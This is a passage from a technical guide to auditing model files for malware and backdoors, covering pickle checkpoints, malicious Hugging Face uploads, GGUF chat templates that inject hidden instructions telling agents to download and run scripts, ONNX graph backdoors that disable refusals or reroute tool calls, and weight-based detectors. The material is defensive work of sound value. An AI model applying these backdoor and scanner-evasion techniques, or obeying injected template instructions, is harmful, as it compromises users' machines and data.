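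These methods are now used outside research. Ali and Case found a Hugging Face model that gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded it. The model used a published evasion method, and people downloaded it 108 times over three days without a warning from the platform's scanners. A much simpler check of the file size would have exposed it, because the repository described a language model that should have had about 300 megabytes of weights, but the weights file was 10.2 kilobytes.

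Because scanners miss files, the safer policy is to admit only known contents and to discard everything else. For a PyTorch checkpoint, this means keeping the tensors and leaving the pickle behind:

1. Record the SHA-256 digest of the original and scan it.
2. Copy it to an isolated environment with no network access, no passwords or other secrets, and a current version of PyTorch.
3. Load it in restricted mode. If PyTorch refuses, investigate the import it rejected or ask for another format.
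4. Save the tensors as a safetensors file, record its digest, and use only that file from then on.

8kSec recommends essentially this procedure. The new file cannot contain the old pickle instructions, because the safetensors library accepts only tensors and text metadata. But if malicious code ran during step 3 and altered the weights in memory, the new file would contain the altered weights. An auditor can check for this by comparing the converted tensors with the number blocks in the original archive, which ordinary archive software can extract without running the pickle.

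### How common malicious files are

Malicious files are rare relative to the number of models online, and estimates depend heavily on what the searchers count. OODA Loop's *Hackers Have Uploaded Thousands Of Malicious Files To Hugging Face Repository* (2024) reported that the security firm Protect AI had found more than 3,000 malicious files on Hugging Face. One was disguised as a model from the genetics company 23andMe and searched for passwords to cloud computing accounts. People downloaded it thousands of times before anyone noticed.

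Ali and Case found their 41 malicious models among 105,000 that users uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, or about one in 2,600. They found none among 40,000 models on two other platforms. The true number may be higher, since ModelShield missed 3 of the 8 malicious models in the 10,000 that the static scanners also checked. Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One was the remote-control model, and the other posed as a LoRA adapter, collected information about the computer and sent it to outside servers.

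Popular models seem safer, though many still use pickle. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 9.3% of them. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of these files unsafe, but the researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious.

The largest recent search covered a different format, GGUF, which people use to run language models on their own computers. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models with a total of 2,428 downloads. One person can download a model several times, so there may be fewer victims than the 2,400 given in the title. The scan's results leave out malicious pickle files, so they do not conflict with Ali and Case's figure.

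黃's report for the Hong Kong outlet HK01, *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, states that Hugging Face had removed all five models by 29 November, when downloads had reached 2,807. The removal supports the finding that these models were malicious, but it does not confirm that there were only five. Press reports such as *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) repeat Düzgün's count without adding a second scan.

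### Chat templates

All five models had altered chat templates. A chat template is a small program, written in the Jinja2 template language, that turns a conversation into the exact text a language model reads. It runs before every reply, and the chat window does not show the text it adds.

In three of the models, a certain phrase in the user's message made the template insert a false system instruction directing any agent able to run commands to download and run a script. This was in practice a backdoor, with the phrase as the trigger and the instruction producing the payload. It needed no change to the weights, so an auditor who analysed only the weights would have missed it.

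The other two models had a Windows program hidden after the last tensor, in a part of the file that software for running GGUF models does not read. Their templates contained an instruction to begin each answer with a command that would extract and start the program if the user ran it. According to HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, the attacker uploaded the models on 14 and 16 November and changed the templates only on 26 November. Anyone who read the templates before then would have found nothing wrong, although the files already contained the program. Comparing the file's length with the end of its last tensor would have revealed the extra data. The safetensors library rejects files with extra data after the last tensor.

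Templates normally run in a restricted engine that cannot reach the operating system, and these attacks did not need to escape from it. But that protection has failed at least once. Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners* lists a 2024 vulnerability in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, that let a malicious template take over the computer.

Chat templates are short enough to read in full. An auditor should compare the template with the original developer's version and look for anything beyond formatting, such as commands, web addresses or conditions that depend on particular words. Models in PyTorch and safetensors formats store the template in a separate file, usually tokenizer_config.json or chat_template.jinja. A digest of the weights does not cover that file, so the file needs its own digest.

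## Inspecting an ONNX graph for added logic

An architectural backdoor is a group of added operators, like the extra nodes in the altered sign classifier, that detects a trigger and overrides the model's normal output.

An ONNX file lists the model's operators and connections, so an auditor can look directly for logic added as a backdoor. Added logic is hard to tell from the ordinary logic of a complicated model.

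### From checkerboards to tool calls

The idea goes back to *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022), which added a connection from the input image to a late layer of an image classifier. The connection carried almost no signal on ordinary images but a very large one when a small checkerboard appeared in the corner. On a ten-class test, the modified network's accuracy on clean images was 80.2%, compared with 81.4% for a normal network. With the checkerboard present, its accuracy fell to 10.0%, no better than guessing, but the attacker could not choose which class the network predicted.

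*Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov et al., 2024) presents backdoors that can respond to any chosen pattern and produce any chosen class. It also describes three routes the signal can take from the trigger detector to the output. A separate path runs alongside the network and rejoins it later. A shared path sends the signal through the network's own layers. An interleaved path leaves and rejoins the network several times, with part of the detection at each stage.

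In 2024, the security firm HiddenLayer added backdoors to the graphs of finished ONNX files, a technique it called ShadowLogic. One altered image classifier labelled any picture with a pure red patch as a tench, a kind of fish. Another changed every prediction of "German shepherd" to "Pomeranian", so the picture needed no added mark. An altered object detector stopped reporting a person whenever a person and a cup appeared together. HiddenLayer also made Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft, output a fixed sentence after a trigger phrase.

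The researchers later used the technique to switch off language models' refusals. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) reports that with the trigger phrase, Phi-3 complied with 62% and Llama 3.2 with 70% of a set of harmful requests, all of which both models had refused before. The added operators made the models 1.2% slower, so a user would be unlikely to notice.

The most recent version, *Agentic ShadowLogic* (Divyanshu, 2026), targets agents. Divyanshu altered an ONNX version of Phi-4 so that when the model wrote a web address in a tool call (a structured request to run an outside program), the request went through the attacker's server. The server recorded the request and passed it on, so the user still received the expected page. The trigger is something the model does in normal use, not a phrase in the user's message. An auditor who tested the model with unusual prompts and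 read only its replies could miss the backdoor, although it leaves clear traces in the graph.

### Why the logic survives fine-tuning and conversion

Suppose f(x) is the list of class scores that the normal network gives for an image x, and d(x) is the output of a trigger detector, which is 0 for ordinary images and 1 when the trigger is present. In one of Langford and colleagues' designs, the altered network computes

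f(x) × (1 − d(x)).

For an ordinary image, the altered network's output equals f(x), but for an image with the trigger, every score is 0, whatever the network's weights are. Fine-tuning changes the weights inside f to reduce errors on the training images. If none of those images contains the trigger, the altered network gives the same scores as the normal one and responds in the same way to every change in the weights. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't push the weights to counteract the detector, and the detector has no trained weights to change.

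Langford and colleagues confirmed this by training normal and altered networks from the same random starting point. The final weights matched bit for bit, so analysing them could not have distinguished the two networks.

The argument depends on a detector that does not fire on ordinary images. If it sometimes fires on them during training, the network can learn to compensate. Bober-Irizar and colleagues searched automatically for backdoored architectures, and the ones they found lost their backdoors within a few rounds of fine-tuning.

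*Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025) compares a graph backdoor with one made by fine-tuning, using a small network that detects people in pictures. The table shows how often each network gave the attacker's answer on pictures with the trigger.

| Network | Before clean fine-tuning | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the graph | 100% | 100% |
| Backdoor made by fine-tuning | 73.8% | 35.7% |

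The unaltered network mistakenly gave the same answer on 36.2% of these pictures, so fine-tuning had effectively removed the backdoor in the weights. The graph backdoor also worked after conversion from PyTorch to ONNX and then to TensorRT, NVIDIA's format for running models quickly. A converter has to preserve what a model computes, and it cannot distinguish added operators from original ones.

This test covered one small image network and was run by a company that sells a scanner for such backdoors. Schulz and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor in their language models survives fine-tuning, but they consider it plausible because the backdoor has the same kind of structure.

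### Why reading the model code is unreliable

With a PyTorch checkpoint, the added logic would be in the Python code that defines the network. Two small studies suggest that even an experienced reader might not spot it there.

Langford and colleagues asked 11 people, mostly computer science students, to look for backdoors in model code, with two minutes for each file. The participants found the backdoor in 37% of reviews of backdoored models and flagged harmless code in 40% of reviews of clean models. Ordinary code that downloads trained weights was a common false positive. The 37% is a share of reviews, and few of the participants were professionals, but Childress and colleagues cite it as a share of professional reviewers.

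In a later study, reviewers had more time but did worse. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, showed 14 machine-learning practitioners clean and backdoored versions of the code for each of two models that handle images and text. The added code made up 1–1.5% of each file. After 15 minutes, nobody had raised a security concern, and participants preferred the backdoored version in 18 of 28 choices. The researchers then warned them that a backdoor might be present and gave them five more minutes, in which one person found one of the two backdoors.

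Both studies are too small to give a reliable detection rate, but they suggest that auditors should compare the model with a trusted version instead of relying on reading it carefully.

### What a normal graph looks like

Suppose the sign classifier is a ResNet-18, a common image classifier with a public, regular structure. It has 20 convolutions, and during training a batch normalisation step follows each one and rescales its output. The exporter, the software that writes the ONNX file, usually folds these steps into the convolutions' weights, so the graph should have 49 nodes.

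The table compares it with two harmless variants and an invented suspect file. Relu is an operator that replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Operator | Normal export | Batch normalisation kept separate | Some Relu nodes merged | Suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv | 20 | 20 | 11 | 20 |
| Conv with Relu built in | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| BatchNormalization | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Relu | 17 | 17 | 8 | 17 |
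| Add | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| MaxPool, GlobalAveragePool, Flatten and Gemm | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Slice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Comparisons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Where | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Other nodes between the comparisons and Where | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 49 | 69 | 40 | 61 |

The types of operator are more useful than the total number of nodes, which is a poor guide because one of the harmless graphs has more nodes than the suspect. A ResNet-18 does not need operators that cut its input into pieces (Slice), compare values or choose between two results (Where).

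Other export settings change the counts too. A newer exporter may write the final averaging step as ReduceMean instead of GlobalAveragePool, or use Reshape instead of Flatten. Graph optimisers may merge nodes, remove them or replace them with their own operators. The auditor needs to know which exporter and settings produced a file before treating a different count as suspicious.

### Validating the file and listing its parts

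The inspection starts with onnx.checker, which tests whether a file follows the ONNX specification. It catches damaged and malformed files, but a backdoor made of standard operators passes because it is valid ONNX. The auditor then fixes the input size and runs shape inference, which works out the dimensions of the data on each connection without running the model. These dimensions make the graph much easier to read by showing, for example, where a whole photograph shrinks to a single true-or-false value.

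The auditor next lists every operator and how often it appears. The list must include operators in graphs nested inside other nodes and in the bodies of any functions that the file defines. It should also give each operator's domain, the named set it belongs to. An unfamiliar domain means a custom operator, whose code the auditor has to find and check separately. Some custom operators are harmless. For example, ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's software for running ONNX models, uses its own operator when it merges a convolution with a Relu.

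The auditor should also list the path of every external data file. Each path should lead to a file that came with the model, inside the same folder.

### Comparing the graph with a fresh export

The most useful comparison is with a graph that the auditor exports from the published architecture. This does not require trusted weights. For example, a ResNet-18 with random weights has the same operators and connections as a trained one if the number of classes and the export settings match.

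The code for the fresh export must come from the original developer, not from the sender. Ring and Divyanshu put their backdoor in the PyTorch code and then exported it. A second export from that code would contain the same backdoor, so comparing it with the suspect model would show no difference.

The auditor also has to choose the right published version to compare against. Langford and colleagues point out that the ResNet-18 in PyTorch's own library differs in small ways from the original design and from a popular community version. A difference in one convolution's settings might only mean that the sender started from another version, but a new branch that compares pixel values is harder to explain that way.

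Node names often change between exports, so the comparison should match nodes by operator, settings, dimensions and connections. In the example, 49 of the suspect model's nodes match the fresh export, and the auditor needs to explain the other 12.

Schulz and colleagues recommend recording a digest of each trusted graph, keeping public registries of these digests and comparing graphs automatically before every release. A mismatch is only weak evidence of tampering, because harmlessly switching exporters also changes the digest. The digest must cover the operators and connections as well as the weights, since a graph backdoor can leave the original weights untouched.

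Optimisation can change a model's behaviour as well as its structure. Schulz and colleagues cite a test of the ONNX Optimizer on more than 500 models, in which about 9.2% of optimisations crashed or produced an invalid model. Nearly 30% of the classifiers had a different accuracy afterwards. If possible, the auditor should compare unoptimised graphs first, then check the optimised version that will be deployed.

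### Tracing paths from input to output

Path tracing follows the data from the model's inputs to its outputs. In a normal ResNet-18, the input image goes to only one node, the first convolution. The network then has eight blocks, each with a main route and a shortcut that rejoin at an Add node. This gives 2⁸ = 256 paths from input to output, so parallel paths alone are not suspicious.

The auditor can delete the first convolution from a copy of the graph and check whether the input still connects to the output. In a normal ResNet-18 it does not, because all 256 paths between them pass through that convolution. In the suspect model, the input also goes to the three Slice nodes, so a path to the output remains through the comparisons and the Where node.

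This test finds a separate path that starts at the input but can miss one that starts further along. Langford and colleagues argue that an auditor can concentrate on places where the data has a known meaning, such as the raw input and the final output, because an attacker who does not know the future weights cannot interpret the values in between. That makes sense when the victim will train the network. But in a finished ONNX file, the attacker knows the weights and can interpret the values at any layer, so the auditor has to check the middle of the graph too.

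Tracing the graph backwards from the output helps to find added logic. A normal ResNet-18 ends in a Gemm node, which calculates the class scores, but the suspect model ends in a Where node, which selects either those scores or a stored set. Tracing would also reveal HiddenLayer's "German shepherd" backdoor, although that backdoor never used the original image.

In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) automated path tracing for a narrower problem. Servers often run several users' requests together in a batch, and an added branch can copy one user's data into another user's answer. Their tool labels each user's input and follows the labels through every operator. If an operator adds a value from user 1 to a value from user 2, the result carries both labels. The graph is safe for a given input size if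 each user's output carries only that user's label.

The researchers ran the tool on 1,680 ONNX model files from Hugging Face. It proved that 361 did not mix users' data and found mixing in 269, caused by an ordinary operator that stores numbers at lower precision. The operator sets its scale from the smallest and largest values in the whole batch, so one user's input can slightly affect the rounding of another's. They found no sign that anyone had planted the operator.

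The tool gave neither result for the other 1,050 files. It requires fixed data sizes and a tracing rule for every operator in the graph. A proof also covers only one input size and one kind of harm. The sign classifier could pass and still misread every stop sign that has a yellow square on it, because the square and the wrong answer belong to the same user.

### Examining comparisons, selections and constants

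After finding unexplained nodes, the auditor needs to work out what they do. For a comparison, this means finding which data it reads and which stored value it compares that data with. For a selection, it means finding what controls the choice and what the two options are. In the suspect model, the comparisons test for high red, high green and low blue values, which together make yellow. The alternative scores strongly favour "speed limit".

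Language models are harder to inspect because they normally use comparisons and selections. For example, an attention mask stops a model from using later words when it predicts the next one, and it often appears in the graph as Where nodes. The mask usually depends on token positions, not on which words the tokens represent. Some models also compare each token with the padding token, which fills unused space. A comparison with several other specific tokens is more unusual, especially if its result can change the model's output.

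The graph of Divyanshu's altered Phi-4 contains several signs of added logic: an If node, comparisons with the tokens that open and close a tool call, tests on a few positions in the model's cache (its stored record of earlier tokens), and a short list of whole numbers. The model's tokenizer, which converts between numbers and text, decodes the list to the address of the attacker's server. Auditors should decode any short list of whole numbers that the architecture does not explain.

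Searching for suspicious operator names is not enough. Schulz and colleagues replaced a visible condition with ordinary arithmetic. Langford and colleagues found 1,067 exact ways to build one basic logical test from four common operations, so no list of forbidden combinations could cover them all. They suggest looking instead for long chains of operations with no trained weights. This produces false alarms, because some normal activation functions have the same structure. They also point out that part of the graph of YOLOv5, a harmless object detector, looks much like a backdoor.

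Netron, a free viewer, displays the operators in an ONNX file. Torchviz, which draws PyTorch models, shows only the parts with trainable weights, so it leaves out most architectural backdoors.

### Removing a suspicious branch

The auditor can test whether a branch affects the model's output on clean inputs by removing it from a copy of the model. In the example, this means deleting the 12 extra nodes and connecting Gemm directly to the output. The auditor then runs both versions on the same clean photographs, using the same software with optimisation turned off. If the branch is dormant, the outputs should be identical.

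Suppose an image classifier gives identical outputs on 1,000 photographs with and without the branch. If these are a fair sample of ordinary photographs, the auditor can be 95% confident that the branch affects fewer than about 0.3% of them. The classifier therefore doesn't need the branch for its normal work, but this doesn't show that anyone added it maliciously. The branch might be left over from testing, or handle a rare case that the sample did not include.

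If the outputs do change, the branch could be a normal part of the model or a backdoor that sometimes fires by accident. The auditor has to go back to the comparisons and constants to tell which.

The strongest evidence comes from comparing the model's outputs with and without the suspect branch. The branch's constants suggest a yellow trigger, so the auditor can add a yellow square to photographs of stop signs and run both versions. If the original classifies the signs as "speed limit" and the copy without the branch classifies them as "stop", the branch causes the change.

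An auditor who wants to use the model can copy its weights into the fresh export, which is safer than trimming the suspect graph. The normal ResNet-18 graph has 42 stored tensors, two for each of the 20 convolutions and two for Gemm. The auditor copies the 42 matching tensors from the suspect file and discards everything else. The new file then has only the published operations, but any backdoor in the copied weights will still be there.

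Some architectures are too unusual to compare or trim in this way. For these, Briglia and colleagues propose monitoring the model while it runs. Their detector learns how data normally changes from layer to layer and flags inputs that produce a different pattern. On one model it flagged 92.4% of triggered inputs and 9.9% of clean ones. On another it flagged all 500 triggered inputs and 2.6% of clean ones. It can only catch a backdoor when someone uses the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for inspecting one before deployment.

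### Commercial scanner rules

Some commercial scanners look for architectural backdoors automatically, and one widely used rule is PAIT-ONNX-200. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats*, an architectural backdoor is typically "a parallel path from model input to model output". Harmless models can also fit that description. For example, a game-playing model may have an input that lists forbidden moves and connects almost directly to the output to rule them out.

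The rule has flagged models from well-known publishers. Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* records a scan on 27 July 2026 of a model under NVIDIA's name. The entry describes the threat as "ONNX Model Contains Architectural Backdoor" but gives the result as "Suspicious". It does not identify a node, a path or a trigger, so a reader cannot check the finding from the entry alone. The finding is a reason to inspect the model's graph, but it is not evidence that NVIDIA published a backdoor.

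The same rule had earlier flagged SoccerTwos.onnx, a model that plays a simulated football game. In one part of their survey, Childress and colleagues treat the flagged models as suspicious rather than confirmed, because they say no public analysis had shown that such branches could be triggered. Elsewhere, they call the scanner's findings the first confirmed examples. The cautious description fits the evidence better, because nobody had published a working trigger.

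HiddenLayer's scanner detected the graph backdoors described in *Persistent Backdoors* and *Agentic ShadowLogic*. The company made those backdoors itself, and neither article gives a false-positive rate. Results on other people's backdoors and on a large set of clean models would be more informative.

When a scanner flags a model, the auditor should ask the vendor which nodes caused the alert and apply the checks above to those nodes. Palo Alto Networks recommends viewing the graph in Netron or contacting the model's creator. If the model passes the scan, the fresh comparison is still worth doing, because the scanner may miss an unfamiliar design.

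### Normal graphs with backdoored weights

A graph check cannot detect a backdoor that uses only the model's normal operations. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) put malicious code in the software that trains a model, where it strengthened the effect of poisoned training images. A single poisoned image was enough for an attack success rate above 97%. The attack added almost nothing to the structure of the exported graphs, and inspecting them in Netron did not reveal it.

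Malicious code in the software that runs a model can change the results of a clean file. Inspecting the file would not reveal this, so the auditor also needs to get that software from a trusted source. Compilers can also add logic after the inspection.

Even if the graph matches the fresh export and the software is trustworthy, the weights can still contain a backdoor. A standard ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights, and inspecting the graph doesn't show which ones to suspect.

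## Screening weights with statistics and trained classifiers

A weight screen computes statistics from the suspect model's weights and compares them with the same statistics from models known to be clean or backdoored. The auditor does not need to know the trigger or the payload, and usually needs no input data. Checking one more model is quick, but building the screen takes a lot of work because someone has to collect or train enough comparable models first.

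### How TrojAI tested detectors

Much of the evidence on weight screens comes from TrojAI, which ran in rounds, each with its own task, such as finding objects in photographs or answering questions about a text. The models ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion weights.

In most rounds, the test teams published a labeled training set of models and kept a test set and a holdout set secret. Competitors sent their detectors as software to NIST, the US standards institute, which ran them on the secret models in virtual machines with no network access. This stopped competitors from examining the test models by hand. They could still submit about twice a day and adjust their detectors to the scores, so the holdout set measured how far a detector had overfitted to the test set.

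TrojAI tests detectors on hidden models, which makes its results more credible than those of researchers who build both the models and the detector. But the hidden models came from the same process as the models used to train the detectors. A high score therefore shows that a detector works on new models similar to those in its training set, and a model downloaded from a stranger may differ from them.

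### From weights to a suspicion score

Reese and colleagues describe several weight screens, most of which follow the same steps:

1. Collect labelled models that resemble the suspect in architecture and task.
2. Compute the same list of features, such as averages and norms, for each layer of every model.
3. Train a classifier on these lists and their labels. Random forests, which combine the votes of many simple decision trees, are a common choice.
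4. Choose a threshold using labelled models that the classifier has not seen.
5. Compute the suspect's features and compare its score with the threshold.

With few labelled models, a long list of features will contain some that separate the clean models from the backdoored ones by luck. If there are five of each, a useless feature has a 2 in 252 chance of separating them perfectly in one direction or the other. Among 1,000 independent useless features, about eight would do so.

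The labelled models should also match the suspect model's numerical precision. Reese and colleagues warn that quantisation and pruning (removing weights to shrink a model) can change the weights in ways that resemble a backdoor or hide one.

Most screens produce only a score, so a flagged model needs further checks to show what the backdoor does. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) is an exception, since it can read a trigger word from the weight delta of some small language models.

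### Norms, singular values and stable rank

The simplest features are the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation and kurtosis of a layer's weights. Kurtosis is high when a few values lie far from the rest. A screen can compute these statistics for the whole layer, which produces fewer features, or for each channel, which can reveal a change that affects only a small part of the layer.

Other features treat the layer as a matrix. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, measures the overall size of the weights. Singular values show how that size is distributed. A matrix turns one list of numbers into another, stretching some directions more than others. The singular values are the stretch factors along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest is the spectral norm.

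Stable rank combines the two norms:

stable rank = (Frobenius norm)² ÷ (spectral norm)².

The squared Frobenius norm equals the sum of the squared singular values. A matrix with singular values 1, 1, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 4 ÷ 1 = 4, because all four directions matter equally. A matrix with singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of (9 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 9 = 1.33, because one direction dominates.

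A backdoor can have this effect because it links one trigger to one payload, and training may create that link by strengthening mainly one direction. Clean training can also produce a dominant direction, so a stable rank of 1.33 is suspicious only if the same layer usually has a much higher stable rank in comparable clean models.

The weights of a convolution form a four-dimensional array. Different ways of flattening this array into a matrix give different singular values, so the auditor has to flatten it in the same way for every model.

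### Why the order of neurons matters

Neurons within a layer have no natural order. Swapping two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's output, because the next layer adds up the same contributions in a different order. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings.

Any detector that compares weights by position has trouble with networks trained from different random starting weights, because the neuron in position seven may do unrelated jobs in each network. An attacker could also reorder a backdoored model's neurons without affecting the backdoor. Models fine-tuned from the same base are easier to compare, because fine-tuning usually leaves each neuron in its original place.

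One solution is to use features that stay the same when neurons change places, such as the mean, the norms and the singular values. Another is to sort the weights in each tensor from smallest to largest before comparing them, so that (0.2, −0.5, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.2, −0.5) both become (−0.5, 0.2, 0.9). Sorting keeps every value but discards information about which neurons each weight connects.

As a third approach, a TrojAI team from the research institute SRI designed neural networks that read raw weights but ignore their order. On a round of models that detect malicious PDF files, these networks reached an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for the team's histograms of weights and singular values. Another team's simple statistics reached 0.99 on the same round. SRI's networks also needed more than 24 gigabytes of graphics memory to analyse ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights.

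### Linear classifiers and reference subtraction

A linear classifier can use a model's weights as features. It multiplies each weight by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the model has a backdoor. Khilar reports that Huster and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers of this kind after subtracting the weights of a reference model.

Subtracting the base model's weights from a fine-tuned model's weights leaves only the changes made by fine-tuning. For example, a weight of 0.500 in the base might become 0.502 in a clean fine-tuned model and 0.510 in a backdoored one. Subtraction leaves 0.002 and 0.010, which are easier to compare, especially when the labelled models have several different bases.

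Reese and colleagues describe a linear method that tests each tensor separately, keeps the 25 that best distinguish clean from backdoored models, and then selects the 1,000 most useful weights within them. On models that answer questions about a text, subtracting a reference model's weights raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.97. On one object-detection round, it raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96, but on a later one the method performed close to chance with or without the subtraction.

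Whether to sort the weights depends on how the models were initialized. The table compares the linear method with and without sorting. The first three rows come from a separate competition in 2022, which supplied 250 labelled models for each task, and the last two come from TrojAI.

| Models | Starting weights | AUC without sorting | AUC with sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks for handwritten digits | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
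| ResNet-18 networks for ten kinds of picture | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformers for traffic signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| ResNet networks for street scenes | Usually pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformers for street scenes | Usually pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting helped when the neurons were out of alignment but hurt when they were already aligned. In a smaller experiment with clothing-image classifiers, the sorted method needed only 20 labelled models to reach an AUC above 0.95, and it reached up to 0.99 when the training and test models had different triggers. These networks were very small, so an auditor should not expect 20 models to be enough for a large one.

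### TrojAI's results by task

The next table gives AUCs for two kinds of weight screen, a classifier trained on layer statistics and the linear method with reference subtraction and no sorting. The last column shows the best result from the other detectors that Reese and colleagues list alongside the linear method.

| Task | Layer statistics | Linear method | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
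| Malware detection, first round | 0.99 | – | – |
| Malware detection, second round | 0.99 | – | – |
| Malware detection, third round | 0.72 | – | – |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Language (question answering) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

For the object-detection, language and reinforcement-learning rounds, the competitors had between 120 and 238 labelled models, far more than most auditors have.

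Methods that worked well on one set of models did not always work well on the next, even for similar tasks. Layer statistics ranked the models almost perfectly in the first two malware rounds, but in the third they ranked about 28% of the pairs of clean and backdoored models in the wrong order.

The probabilities were less reliable than the rankings. TrojAI's original measure was cross-entropy, where lower is better and a detector that always outputs 50% scores 0.69. The layer-statistics detector scored 0.97 in the third malware round, so its probabilities were worse than a constant 50%, although its ranking was better than chance. A threshold of 50% would be hard to justify for such a detector.

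Speed was the main advantage. Screening all the models in a round took 9 to 50 minutes, except in the object detection round, which took about 34 hours because the team extracted many more features and computed singular values for many large tensors.

### Why larger models are harder to screen

With the dataset and trigger type fixed, Reese and colleagues found that detection by layer statistics was less accurate on larger models. One likely reason is that a larger network can spread a backdoor across more neurons. Suppose the backdoor has to add 15 to the "speed limit" score. Five neurons would each have to add 3, which might require noticeably large weights, but 1,500 neurons would each have to add only 0.01.

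The difficulty of the model's normal task also matters, because an easier task leaves a network more room for a backdoor. Khilar notes that Huster and colleagues similarly suggested that models with spare capacity might hide a backdoor well enough to defeat weight analysis.

Reese and colleagues advise caution about the trend because other things change along with size. Larger models have more layers and therefore more features, so the classifier needs more labelled examples. Architectures also differ, and backdoors may be easier to see in ResNet networks than in the older VGG design. An attacker also doesn't have to spread a backdoor out in a large model, as the edits to a handful of neurons in an 8-billion-weight model showed. Even so, TrojAI's trigger-reconstruction detectors generally handled large models better than its weight screens did.

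### Detectors for adapters

Adapters are better suited to weight screening because the weight delta is directly available and an auditor can easily train labelled example adapters for a particular base model. The inputs to the three detectors described here range in size from a billion numbers to one.

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) used a small neural network to classify LoRA adapters as clean or backdoored from nearly all the available information. The network's input was the full-size weight delta of each LoRA update, recovered by multiplying the update's two thin matrices. This delta has the same shape whatever the adapter's rank. For a Llama model with 7 billion weights, the input was 64 matrices of 4,096 × 4,096, or more than a billion numbers.

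The method was trained and tested on a collection of 13,300 adapters built for that purpose. With a separate classifier for each base model, accuracy was between 98% and 100% on seven base models, the largest with 13 billion weights. In one experiment, 100 labelled adapters were enough for 97% accuracy and 200 for 100%.

After training on rank-256 adapters, the classifier was at least 96% accurate on adapters with ranks from 8 to 2,048. But a classifier trained on adapters with rare-word triggers was only 50% accurate on adapters with other kinds of trigger, which is no better than guessing.

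Sometimes a classifier did poorly on a new trigger type only because its threshold was wrong. One trained on adapters with inserted-sentence triggers was 64% accurate when the trigger was a biblical writing style. Its AUC was 0.965, so it still ranked the adapters well, and a different threshold would have separated them much better. However, an auditor who does not know the trigger type cannot tell which threshold to use. Training on three trigger types and averaging several classifiers raised accuracy on the fourth type to between 90% and 95%. A base model with matrices of a different size needs a new classifier.

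Sun and colleagues call the detector robust against attackers who alter their adapters to avoid it, because the alterations usually damaged the backdoor. But in one of their tests, an attacker who could train a copy of the detector evaded it about 65% of the time, with no loss of clean accuracy and an average attack success rate of 79%.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduced each adapter to 20 numbers, five from each of four attention matrices in one late layer. Attention is the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens. The five numbers are the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, the kurtosis, the largest singular value's share of the sum of all the singular values, and the entropy, which is high when the singular values are similar in size. For the singular values 1, 1, 1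 and 1 used above, the share is 25% and the entropy is 1.39. For 3, 1, 1 and 1, the share rises to 50% and the entropy falls to 1.24.

For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights, a linear classifier was trained and its threshold set using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. Each classifier then labeled 50 new clean and 50 new backdoored adapters without error. Zero false alarms among 50 clean adapters is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 6%. The new backdoored adapters had the same two kinds of trigger as the training ones, so the test did not cover unfamiliar attacks.

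The classifier and its threshold are meant for only one base model. The most informative feature was kurtosis for Llama, entropy for Gemma and the largest singular value's share for Qwen. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not try to evade the detector.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested a statistic that measures how much the Frobenius norms of the LoRA updates vary across an adapter, after adjusting each norm for the matrix's dimensions. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, it perfectly separated 4 clean adapters from 30 backdoored ones (AUC 1.00). On the 7-billion-weight version, with 4 clean and 19 backdoored adapters, the AUC fell to 0.65, and none of the other statistics Lelle compared exceeded 0.70.

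The cause was ordinary variation between training runs. At 1.5 billion weights, the backdoor shifted the number by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters. At 7 billion, the shift was about a quarter of that standard deviation, so changing the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data, changed the number more than adding the backdoor did. More clean adapters would have given a better estimate of this variation but would not have reduced it.

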